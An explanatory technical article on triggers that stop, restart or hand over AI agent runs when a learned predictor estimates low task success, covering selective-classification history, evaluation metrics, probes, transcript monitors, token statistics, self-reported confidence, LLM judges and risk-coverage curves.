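# Stopping or handing over AI agents when predicted task success is low

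## What a success-based trigger decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages, editing and running code, or calling other software, and uses the results to choose its next action. Agents often fail, and a failing agent can keep spending money for a long time before it gives up or delivers a wrong answer. A success-based trigger cuts such attempts short by using a separate, learned model to monitor the agent's work and estimate how likely the task is to succeed. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the trigger halts the agent, restarts it, switches to another model or passes the work to a person. The cruder and more common alternative is a step budget, which ends the attempt at a fixed limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill language models), regardless of how the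 work is going.

### Runs and verdicts

A run, also called a trajectory, episode or rollout, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to the last. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as the user's prompt followed by alternating actions and observations. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as an error message or a search result. Nobody knows the length of a run in advance, since it depends on the task and on chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another.

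The verdict on whether an agent succeeded comes at the end of the task. For coding tasks, it usually comes from hidden tests, which are programs the agent never sees that check whether its code does what the task requires. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger in WebShop, a shopping environment where the agent must search, choose among products and options, and buy an item that matches the user's request. The verdict there depends on the completed purchase. Where no mechanical check exists, as with a written summary, a person or another language model reads the result and passes or fails it. Both papers reduce the verdict to a single yes or no, which is convenient but means that code passing nine tests out of ten counts as a failure. A predictor trained on test results also learns to predict whether work will pass the tests, so if the tests are poor,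 it will let poor work through.

A success predictor is a model that estimates, from the run so far, the chance that the run will end in success. A failure score reverses the scale, so a higher score means failure is more likely. The predictor learns from past runs with known outcomes by finding what the early parts of failed runs have in common. It predicts the final outcome rather than grading the latest step, and the two can differ. An agent can make a bad edit at step four and repair it at step six, or take twenty sensible steps in the wrong file. Runs that look identical at step five can also end differently, so even an ideal predictor would give many runs a middling score.

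Predictors use different inputs. Sadhuka and colleagues start from the scores that another model, a verifier, gives the run after each action. Ruan and colleagues use the agent's internal activations, the numbers its language model computes while producing text. A check is a point in the run when the system consults the predictor and the trigger may fire. Ruan and colleagues place a check after each of the first six rounds of a run.

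### Declining, halting, handing over

An operator who doubts that an agent will succeed can act on the doubt at different times and in different ways.

An agent that declines a task does so before the first step, when it has used no resources but the only evidence is the task itself. The closest equivalent in the older literature is what *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls a separated rejector, a filter that decides whether an input should reach the main model. Such a filter works with any model and saves the most when the model is expensive to run, but it has no information about how the model handles the input. Designers therefore typically use it only for novelty rejection, which turns away inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs on which the model has failed to learn the right relationship, and catching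 those requires the model's own output. For an agent, a filter might detect that a task involves an obscure programming language, but it could hardly predict that the agent will misread the third file it opens.

Halting midway uses that later evidence, but by then the agent has already spent part of the cost of the run. Halting saves the rest and gives up any remaining chance that the run would succeed. The task stays undone unless somebody restarts it.

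A handoff passes the unfinished run to a person. The task may still get done, but the person's time also costs money. *Learning with Rejection* gives two similar examples from other systems. When a diagnostic program abstains, somebody pays for additional medical tests, and when a telephone system abstains, a customer representative takes the call. Both outcomes are often more acceptable than a wrong answer. A person who takes over from an agent also has to understand the half-finished work before continuing it.

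Stopping a run and handing it over can have different thresholds. A run with a 40% chance of success may be worth continuing if the only alternative is to abandon it, but not if a competent person is free to take it over.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 coding tasks, one run each. Without intervention, the agent would pass the hidden tests on 600 tasks and fail on 400. A full run costs $1, and a solved task is worth $10 to the company. A trigger stops 190 of the runs, after an average of $0.50 has been spent on each. Of these, 30 would have passed and 160 would have failed. (The figures are invented for easy arithmetic.) Each run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the trigger stopped it and whether it would have passed if left to finish.

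| | The trigger stops the run | The trigger lets the run finish |
|---|---|---|
| The run would have succeeded (600) | False alarm: 30 | Correct continuation: 570 |
| The run would have failed (400) | Correct stop: 160 | Missed failure: 240 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of would-be successful runs on which the trigger fires at least one check, here 30 of 600, or 5%. Papers also call false alarms "false aborts" or "false kills". Success retention is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 95%. Ruan and colleagues call it "success recall", which can be confusing because "recall" can also mean the share of failures that a detector finds. That share is failure capture. Here the trigger stops 160 of 400 would-be failed runs, or 40%.

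A manager who hears "5% false alarms" may think one stop in twenty is a mistake. In the example, 30 of the 190 stops are mistakes, nearly one in six. The 5% figure is also correct, but it has a different denominator.

Two further measures describe what the agent still does by itself. Coverage is the share of all runs the agent is allowed to complete alone (some papers count actions instead of runs), and selective risk is the failure rate among those runs. In the example, the agent completes 810 runs alone and fails on 240 of them, about 30%, compared with 40% without a trigger. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the two quantities as antagonistic. A trigger can lower selective risk by stopping more runs, but this also lowers coverage, eventually to zero.

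In live use, false alarms and correct stops, the two cells in the left-hand column of the table, can't be told apart because nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended. Researchers therefore record every run to the end and work out afterwards where the trigger would have fired. Ruan and colleagues did this with 800 recorded runs for each pairing of agent and environment. This kind of replay fills in all four cells, but it can't show what would have happened if the trigger had actually stopped the run or handed it over.

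### Ranking, and two senses of calibration

Before choosing a threshold, people usually measure a predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The 400 failures and 600 successes in the example form 240,000 such pairs, and a predictor with an AUC of 0.8 would rank 192,000 of them correctly. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a score of 0.3 then means something different. AUC also doesn't measure how well the predictor works at the particular threshold an operator uses.

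"Calibration" has two senses in this literature. A calibrated probability matches observed frequency, so about 30% of the runs that score 0.3 for success do succeed. Threshold calibration means choosing the cutoff from labelled past runs so that the trigger meets a stated error rate, such as a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A predictor that assigns every one of the 1,000 runs a 0.6 chance of success is perfectly calibrated in the first sense, since 60% of the runs do succeed, but it cannot distinguish successful runs from failed ones (its AUC is 0.5). Sadhuka and colleagues make the general point that calibrated scores carry no guarantee about the false-alarm rate. Conversely, scores that are very inaccurate as probabilities can still support a properly calibrated threshold, because the procedure needs only the scores of past successful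 runs.

Threshold calibration is enough for an operator to promise that the trigger will stop no more than one good run in twenty. But if the operator wants to weigh the money still to be spent against the chance of a $10 success, runs with a predicted success of 0.3 must actually succeed about 30% of the time.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option, which lets a classifier give no answer, is decades older than language models. C. K. Chow first studied it in 1957, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rejection rule for pattern recognition and the relation between errors and rejections. Suppose a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting is better exactly when $p < 1-c$. With $c = 0.2$ the classifier answers only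 when $p$ exceeds 0.8, and, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision is the same whether $p$ is above 0.88 or above 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject the terms coverage and risk. Their selective classifier combines a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$ that accepts or rejects each input. Coverage is the average of $g$, and risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs, $E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]/E[g(X)]$. A user can then choose a tolerable error, say 2%, and ask for the greatest coverage that respects it, without assigning a loss to rejection. Even for simple linear classifiers and noise-free labels, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a distribution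 of data on which a guarantee of zero error forces the classifier to reject everything.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robots whose plans come from a language model. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option ("an option not listed here"), and the model gives each a probability. The program keeps every option above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled past cases (400 here) to ensure that the kept options include the right one as often as the user requires. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, a person chooses among them, or halts the robot when none is right. In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of its trials, against 38% with no help. It relied heavily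 on the person, asking for help in 92% of those trials, although a simpler cutoff rule asked in all of them. The guarantee assumes that the person answers faithfully and that the robot can physically do what it has chosen. The paper calls the property "calibrated confidence", which in the terms above is closer to threshold calibration than to a calibrated probability. KnowNo asks for help because the next step is ambiguous, whereas a success predictor may trigger even when the agent is fully confident in a hopeless plan.

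### Why agents are a harder case

Stopping an agent differs from rejecting a classifier's input in three ways: the decision can recur throughout the task instead of being made once, the penalty for stopping varies instead of being fixed, and the agent may already have changed its environment.

The trigger reads the predictor's output repeatedly during a run, and a run that would succeed must pass every check. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two checks each pass 98% of such runs. Together they pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Of the company's 600 good runs, each check would stop 12, and six such checks would stop between 12 and 72. We can therefore learn little about the whole trigger's error rate from that of a single check, which is why the definition of a false alarm has to include the words "at any check". Ren and colleagues had a similar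 problem with robots. A robot's action at one step affects what it sees at the next, so a guarantee for isolated questions does not carry over to a sequence. They had to calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by its weakest step.

A run's cost grows with each round. In the notation of Ruan and colleagues, a run that would cost $C$ in total has already cost $c_r$ by round $r$, so stopping it there saves only $C - c_r$. Later checks can use more evidence but save less money. They also apply to a different set of runs, because some have already ended. In Ruan and colleagues' data, over a third finished within the first two rounds. A predictor's AUC at round six therefore describes only the runs that lasted that long, and those may be unusual.

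A success-based trigger may not stop an agent before it does something irreversible. Ren and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Asking which bowl takes a few seconds, while guessing wrong may start a fire. A software agent can similarly send an email or delete a directory before its predicted success drops at all. Halting it afterwards doesn't undo the action, and may leave things worse than either finishing or never starting, as when an agent has moved half the records from one database to another. A success predictor doesn't measure this kind of damage. A run that will pass every test can still do harm along the way, while most runs that will fail only waste a dollar. An operator worried about irreversible actions therefore needs a separate check on those actions before the agent takes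 them.

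## Getting a success prediction early and cheaply enough

Stopping a run saves only the money the agent has not yet spent, so a trigger needs a score that separates likely successes from likely failures early. The score must also be cheap, because the operator pays for checks on every run, including those that would have succeeded without them. In the example of 1,000 coding tasks, the trigger saves $95 by stopping 190 runs halfway. If a full run includes five checks at two cents each, the checks cost about $90, which leaves a net saving of about $5.

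Most of the trained predictors below learn from recorded runs in which every step is labelled with the run's final outcome. This needs no extra labelling, but it is crude because the first steps of a failed run are labelled as failures even if the agent made its fatal mistake much later. The predictors differ mainly in their inputs, which also determine who can use them. Anyone who can see an agent's transcript can give it to another model, but only someone with access to the agent's own language model can use its internal activations.

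### Linear probes on hidden states

A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer of a language model computes for one token. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of these activations into a probability. Ruan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, from one layer per model. For each of the first six rounds, they trained a separate probe, a logistic regression, on the runs still going at that point. They tested three small open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in WebShop and in TextCraft, a text game in which the agent makes a target item by following multi-step recipes. Each pairing of model and environment had 800 runs, from eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks or four attempts at each of 200 WebShop tasks. They scored each run with a probe that had not been trained on that task.

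How early the probes became accurate varied by model and environment. In TextCraft, the AUC after the first round was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.591, reached 0.896 by the third round and later exceeded 0.92, while the probe for Llama-3.2-3B became informative only after the second round. A trigger based only on the first-round prediction would therefore have worked well in TextCraft but badly in WebShop.

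Ruan and colleagues also trained a predictor on the agent's visible behaviour alone. Its inputs were the average probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the run so far, and the number of earlier rounds with error messages. It was barely better than chance in round one and became informative only around rounds three and four. They tested the probe and the behavioural predictor in the same stopping procedure, a cascade of gates set to retain 95% of successes. In WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe saved 41.6% of generated tokens and the behavioural predictor saved 9.9%. In TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe didn't improve it. The comparison covers only these five features, and a model that reads the transcript might predict success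 better than they do.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared hidden states with token probabilities as predictors of success for three open coding models, which worked on Bash, SQL and Python problems for up to ten turns. The main probe averages the hidden states at the ends of all the agent's actions except the final submission, then predicts success from a compressed version of that average. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQL, the probe's AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.743 for a predictor using 48 statistics of token probabilities and 0.624 for average token probability alone. The probe beat the 48 statistics in eight of the nine pairings of model and task type. The exception was a DeepSeek model on Bash, where the probe scored 0.650 and the 48 statistics scored 0.698. A second method, based on how the hidden state moves between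 steps, did best there at 0.727. These results don't show that the probe can predict success early, because it averages over the whole run.

Mammen and colleagues estimate that running a probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per check on an ordinary GPU. Getting the hidden states out of a live system is harder. Both groups recovered them by replaying recorded runs through the model. Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for serving language models, can export hidden states during generation. However, the documented method writes them to shared storage and requires the operator to turn off one of vLLM's optimisations. Ruan and colleagues did not measure the resulting delay or dollar cost.

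The training runs also cost money. Ruan and colleagues give a break-even formula for the number of live runs needed to recover it:

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{s\bar{C} - C_{\text{mon}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{data}}$ is the one-time cost of collecting runs and fitting the probes, $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of a run, $s$ is the fraction of that cost that stopping saves, and $C_{\text{mon}}$ is the monitoring cost per run. Suppose the company spends $800 on 800 training runs, saves 10% of a $1 run, and pays one cent per run for monitoring. It breaks even after about 8,900 runs. If monitoring cost ten cents per run, it would never break even. An operator who already has logs of finished runs has already paid much of the data cost.

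### Small models that read the transcript

An operator who rents a closed model through an API cannot use probes. For this case, Liang, Ma and colleagues (*StopLoss*, 2026) trained a monitor that needs only the text of the agent's recent steps. They collected runs by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 4,867 programming tasks and cut the runs into 61,315 windows. Each window contains the step number and up to three recent actions with their results, shortened to fit 1,600 tokens. They labeled windows from failed runs "abort" and windows from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" at the end of the run.

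They then fine-tuned open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the label, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The monitor's failure score is the probability it assigns to the first token of "abort", relative to the other two labels. Computing the score takes one pass through the model, because the monitor doesn't write an answer. The main version averages five separately trained copies and checks at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on.

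The most important test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The trained monitor had a "tier AUC" of 0.622, while the same base model without training had 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. To compute tier AUC, Liang and colleagues sort the windows into four groups by how much the run has already cost, compute an AUC within each group, and average the results. This prevents a monitor from scoring well just by detecting that a run has become long and expensive. A predictor that used only the step number scored between 0.471 and 0.528 across their four test settings. At the first check, step 5, the ordinary AUC was 0.642 with training and 0.494 without.

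The training works, but the signal is modest. Some errors come from the monitor's narrow window. In one scikit-learn task, the agent was struggling with an unresponsive terminal at step 20, and the monitor gave the run a failure score of 0.955, but the agent recovered and passed the tests. The monitor also learned partly from the habits of the agents in its training data. On the same benchmark, the monitor's tier AUC fell to 0.561 for runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were absent from training.

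Each check costs an estimated $0.000237. This estimate covers about one second of GPU time for all five copies at $0.80 an hour, but not training, idle hardware or the overhead of serving live requests.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu et al., 2026) uses a far smaller monitor. Before training, a language model proposes rules for sorting the raw log of each step into fields such as action, tool, arguments, result and status. After that, the monitor needs no language model. It counts words and word pairs in each record, giving rarer ones more weight, and uses these counts to map the step to a mixture of learned event types. A small recurrent network takes this mixture as input and carries a summary of the run from one step to the next. The data came from agents built on 39 language models and run on four benchmarks, with tasks including web navigation, customer service and command-line work.

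PrefixGuard predicts whether a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps (the horizon), which can be infinite. Short horizons are more useful for giving warnings than for saving steps, since an alarm three steps before the end saves at most three. Longer horizons gave earlier alarms but detected fewer failures on some benchmarks. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUC, depends on how common failure is in the data. On this measure, averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard beat the best older method, a neural network from business-process monitoring, by 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. With a threshold set for a nominal 10% false-alarm rate, it detected between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures.

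Two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failures on three of the benchmarks, but only just before the runs ended, when there was little left to save. Huang and colleagues also found that a recurrent network without the learned event types ranked risks slightly better than the full system (the event types mainly make alarms easier to explain). On two benchmarks, a model with no memory for the order of steps also did better than the full system. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training fairly simple models on full step records with known outcomes.

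### Token probabilities and run statistics

A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, and a low value means that several continuations were plausible. Operators of local models can read these probabilities without extra computation, and some commercial APIs also return them. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) used them to save battery power on laptops. In one of the paper's measurements, a coding agent worked on a task for about ten minutes and made more than 30 model calls, with the graphics processor repeatedly drawing over 40 watts.

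After a given step, AgentStop takes the ten lowest token probabilities from each step so far, because an average would hide a few uncertain tokens among hundreds of routine ones. It also uses the number of tokens in each step and the overlap between neighbouring steps, which rises when the agent repeats itself. A set of decision trees uses these features to predict whether the run will succeed. Pham and colleagues trained a separate set for each combination of agent, type of task and step, and the set chosen for a run checks it once. That check uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, the energy a processor drawing 40 watts uses in about a millisecond.

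AgentStop was tested on web questions and SWE-bench Verified. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the agent, it cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while losing less than 5% of successful runs. The paper's "task utility drop" is the same quantity as the false-alarm rate. Its measure of wasted energy includes the energy used by the checks and by runs that the trigger stopped but that would have succeeded, so the saving already accounts for both.

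Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, wanted a calibrated probability of success. They used logistic regression to combine 48 statistics of the token probabilities, including how they change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and their values at the beginning and end of the run. The hidden-state probe beat these same statistics in eight pairings. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups runs by score and averages the gap between predicted and actual success rates across the groups.

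On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the method reduced this error from 0.656 for the agent's own stated confidence to 0.031, but the AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. On such a hard benchmark, a predictor can remove most of the calibration error just by learning that most runs fail. When Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on multiple-choice questions and applied it to the same exam, it ranked runs as well as a predictor trained on the exam itself, with an AUC of 0.645, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.504.

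They also trained a general version on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, which they had left out of training. It had a calibration error of 0.118 and an AUC of 0.647. However, all of these predictions are made after the run has finished. The single most useful statistic usually described the run's first or last step, and a trigger halfway through could not use statistics from the last step.

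### The agent's own stated confidence

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Small models do this badly without training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for a number from 0 to 100 with every action. In a check on ALFWorld, a text game, the model gave 50 at the first step of all 64 household tasks.

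Hathidara then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. If the agent states confidence $c$ and the run ends with outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), the confidence part of the reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$. When the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c=p$. An agent with a 30% chance of success expects 0.79 if it states 30%, 0.75 if it states 50%, and 0.70 if it states zero, so it has no incentive to exaggerate in either direction.

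On recorded runs, the AUC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld (another text game) and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. The figures pool all steps, so they compare, for example, step 3 of a short successful run with step 30 of a long failed one, and in such comparisons the step number alone is highly informative. A trigger that checks at step 5 can't use the step number this way, because every run it compares is at step 5.

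Hathidara handled the problem well in a second experiment, where the agent learned from its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks. Over the first three steps, where step number does not help predict success, AUC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward used. Task success stayed at about 20%. Calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, though Hathidara attributes much of this drop to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

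The agent attempted each task several times, which also allowed a comparison of successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training did not significantly improve the AUC for this comparison, which was 0.606 before and between 0.585 and 0.661 after. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. In TextWorld, the within-task AUC did improve over the first three steps, by 0.070. A score that only identifies hard tasks can still save money, but an operator could use much of the same information to decline the task before it starts.

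This approach requires access to the model's weights, and it changes the agent as well as the score. At run time, it adds a few extra tokens per step.

### A large model as judge

An operator with no training data can send the transcript to a strong general model and ask it to estimate the chance of failure. Liang and colleagues tested six such judges on the same windows their own monitor received. The results for SWE-bench Verified follow.

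| Monitor | Agent whose runs it scored | Tier AUC | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.622 | $0.0002 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 | $0.0025 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.623 | $0.0077 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.633 | $0.0195 |
| StopLoss | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.561 | $0.0002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.602 | $0.0211 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.602 | $0.0202 |
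| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.747 | $0.0772 |

The GPT judges ranked runs about as well as the small monitor, but across two benchmarks they cost 9 to 74 times as much per check. In the 425 runs used to test stopping with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent's work cost $28.44 in total if every run continued to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on those runs cost $33.20, more than the agent's work itself, while the small monitor's checks cost $0.44.

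Claude Opus 5 had by far the best ranking in the study, but its checks cost 44.9% of what the agent's work would have cost in full, while its stops saved only 16.0% of that amount. On longer and more expensive tasks, the same judge paid for itself. The judges may also have been at a disadvantage because they saw only a window of the transcript, cut to fit a small model, which leaves out the original task description unless the agent restates it. A judge with the whole transcript might predict better, but it would cost even more.

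Huang and colleagues had less success with a judge. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 200 points in recorded runs, whether the run would fail within three more steps, and it did far worse than their small monitor. But the answer depends partly on when runs usually end, which a model with no training on such runs has little basis for knowing.

### Why 0.6 and 0.9 are not comparable

The prediction problems in the two studies were very different, so an AUC near 0.9 for probes and near 0.6 for StopLoss can't show that hidden states are the better source of success predictions.

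The agents fail in different ways. Ruan and colleagues studied small models in simple environments, and had to add formatting instructions for one of them because it produced so many invalid actions. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 355 of 499 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and its failures can look just like successes. In one SymPy task, it reported that its local tests had passed and that it was ready to finish, but its solution then failed the hidden tests. The monitor's highest failure score for the run was 0.550, well below the threshold. An experienced programmer who saw only that window might also have missed the failure.

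The best achievable AUC also depends on the agent and its mix of tasks, and nobody knows what it is for either study. If an agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half, a predictor can reach an AUC of 1.0 by telling the two kinds apart. If the agent has a 50% chance on every task, and random events late in the run decide the outcome, even an ideal predictor will score 0.5 at the start.

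The probes' test was also easier in one respect, because the tasks were new but the environment and agent were the same as in training, whereas Liang and colleagues trained on one collection of programming tasks and tested on another. The unusual tier AUC explains little of the gap, since the ordinary AUC at step 5 was only 0.642.

Comparisons between predictors are informative when they use the same runs, as in the comparisons of probes with token statistics and of the small monitor with the judges. None of these studies tests a hidden-state probe and a predictor trained on transcripts on the same runs, so it is unclear which is better for a given agent. With a closed model, the operator can't use a probe because the hidden states aren't available.

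### What to demand of a score

Before setting a threshold, an operator should know the predictor's AUC at each planned check, counting each run once and including only runs still in progress. The operator should also know what share of the spending remains at that check, because an AUC of 0.65 with 80% of the cost to come may be more useful than 0.90 with 10% to come. An AUC calculated on finished runs, or pooled across all steps, doesn't measure how well the predictor works at a particular check.

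The score should then beat a predictor built from simple facts, such as the step number, the length of the output and the money spent so far. If it doesn't, the operator can use the simple predictor and skip the training.

The test runs should come from tasks that were not used to train the predictor. Otherwise it may just have memorized which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues, for instance, say they have not yet measured their monitor's performance on unseen tasks and agents. An operator who expects to change the agent's model should also test on runs by a model not used in training, because StopLoss's performance dropped so much when it moved from GPT to Claude.

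Running the agent several times on some of the tasks is also useful, because it shows whether good attempts score higher than bad ones at the same task. If they don't, a low score suggests that the task is hard for the agent, and a new attempt by the same agent will probably score low too.

Finally, most of the costs above are estimates from replays, so the operator should measure the cost and delay of a check in the live system and multiply both by the number of checks in a typical run. For StopLoss on SWE-bench Verified, monitoring came to about 1.5% of the cost of the agent's work, so it would still be a small expense if the true figure were two or three times higher. An error of that size would matter much more for a judge that already costs as much as the agent.

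## Reading the trade-off between risk and coverage

AUC measures how well a predictor ranks runs, without reference to a threshold. An operator who sets a threshold also wants to know how many runs the agent will still handle alone and how many of those will fail. A risk-coverage curve shows both for every possible threshold.

### Drawing the curve

To draw one, take recorded runs that all continued to the end, give each a single success score, and sort them from highest to lowest. Set the threshold so high that the agent completes only the top run, then lower it one run at a time. At each position, plot coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. For $N$ runs with scores $s_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), a threshold $t$ gives

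$$c(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t], \qquad r(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ten invented runs, six of them successful, give the following points.

| Score of the next run | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
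| Its outcome | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The right-hand end of a risk-coverage curve is always the agent's failure rate without a trigger. The left-hand end is noisy because it is calculated from very few runs. *GroundControl* (2026), for example, plots a curve for 60 episodes of a navigation agent, so the risk at 20% coverage depends on only 12 episodes. Its second curve uses a graded loss, which increases as the agent's path departs from the shortest route. A graded loss would also work for code that passes nine tests out of ten.

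A useless predictor orders the runs at random, so its curve is flat (apart from noise) at the agent's overall failure rate. A perfect predictor ranks every success above every failure. If the agent succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs, the perfect curve stays at zero until coverage $c$ reaches $p$ and then follows $1 - p/c$. In the running example, coverage is 81% and selective risk is 29.6% (240 of 810 runs). At the same coverage, selective risk would be 40% with a useless predictor and 25.9% with a perfect one, which could remove only 190 of the 400 failures because only 190 runs are excluded. The trigger therefore achieves about three quarters of the risk reduction possible at 81% coverage.

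The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, where lower is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes it by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath. Like AUC, it uses only the score's ranking of the inputs, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out. But it also depends heavily on how often the agent fails. For an agent with success rate $p$, the area is $1-p$ with a useless predictor and $1-p+p\ln p$ with a perfect one. These are 0.40 and 0.094 for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, and 0.10 and 0.005 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. A useless predictor on the better agent scores almost as well as a perfect predictor on the worse one, so comparing AURC across agents is a poor way to compare their predictors.

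The area also gives equal weight to all levels of coverage, although few operators want an agent that completes only a tenth of its tasks, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well. When one method has no adjustable threshold and yields a single point, two methods can only be compared at a fixed coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this by adjusting the other method's threshold until the coverages match, then comparing the risks.

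### Selective classification with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this approach to deep networks. They start with a finished image classifier and a confidence score, and let the user name a tolerable error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. Their algorithm sorts $m$ labelled examples by score and searches for the lowest acceptable cutoff by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about $\log_2 m$ tries. At each cutoff, it counts the errors $k$ among the $n$ accepted examples and solves

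$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}$$

for $b$, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors. If $b$ is below $r^*$, the algorithm tries accepting more examples. Otherwise it accepts fewer. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of tries pays for having looked at several cutoffs. With 1,000 labelled runs and $\delta = 5\%$, for instance, there are ten tries, and a cutoff that accepts 300 runs without a single failure supports a guarantee of about 1.75%, not zero.

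On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to 0.1% and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. A ResNet-50 network answered for 95% of the test images with a target error of 7%, and for 59% with a target of 2%. The error also depended on the choice of score. When they asked a different network for its single best guess and kept 60% of the images, the error was 10% with the network's highest output as the score, but more than 20% with a score based on how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of it.

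The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. It also can't compensate for a poor score: if an agent fails on 40% of its runs and the score ranks them at random, no cutoff will bring selective risk down to 10%. The guarantee covers a single decision per input, so a trigger that checks a run repeatedly needs a different procedure. It limits the failure rate among accepted cases, whereas most agent triggers limit the share of good runs they stop.

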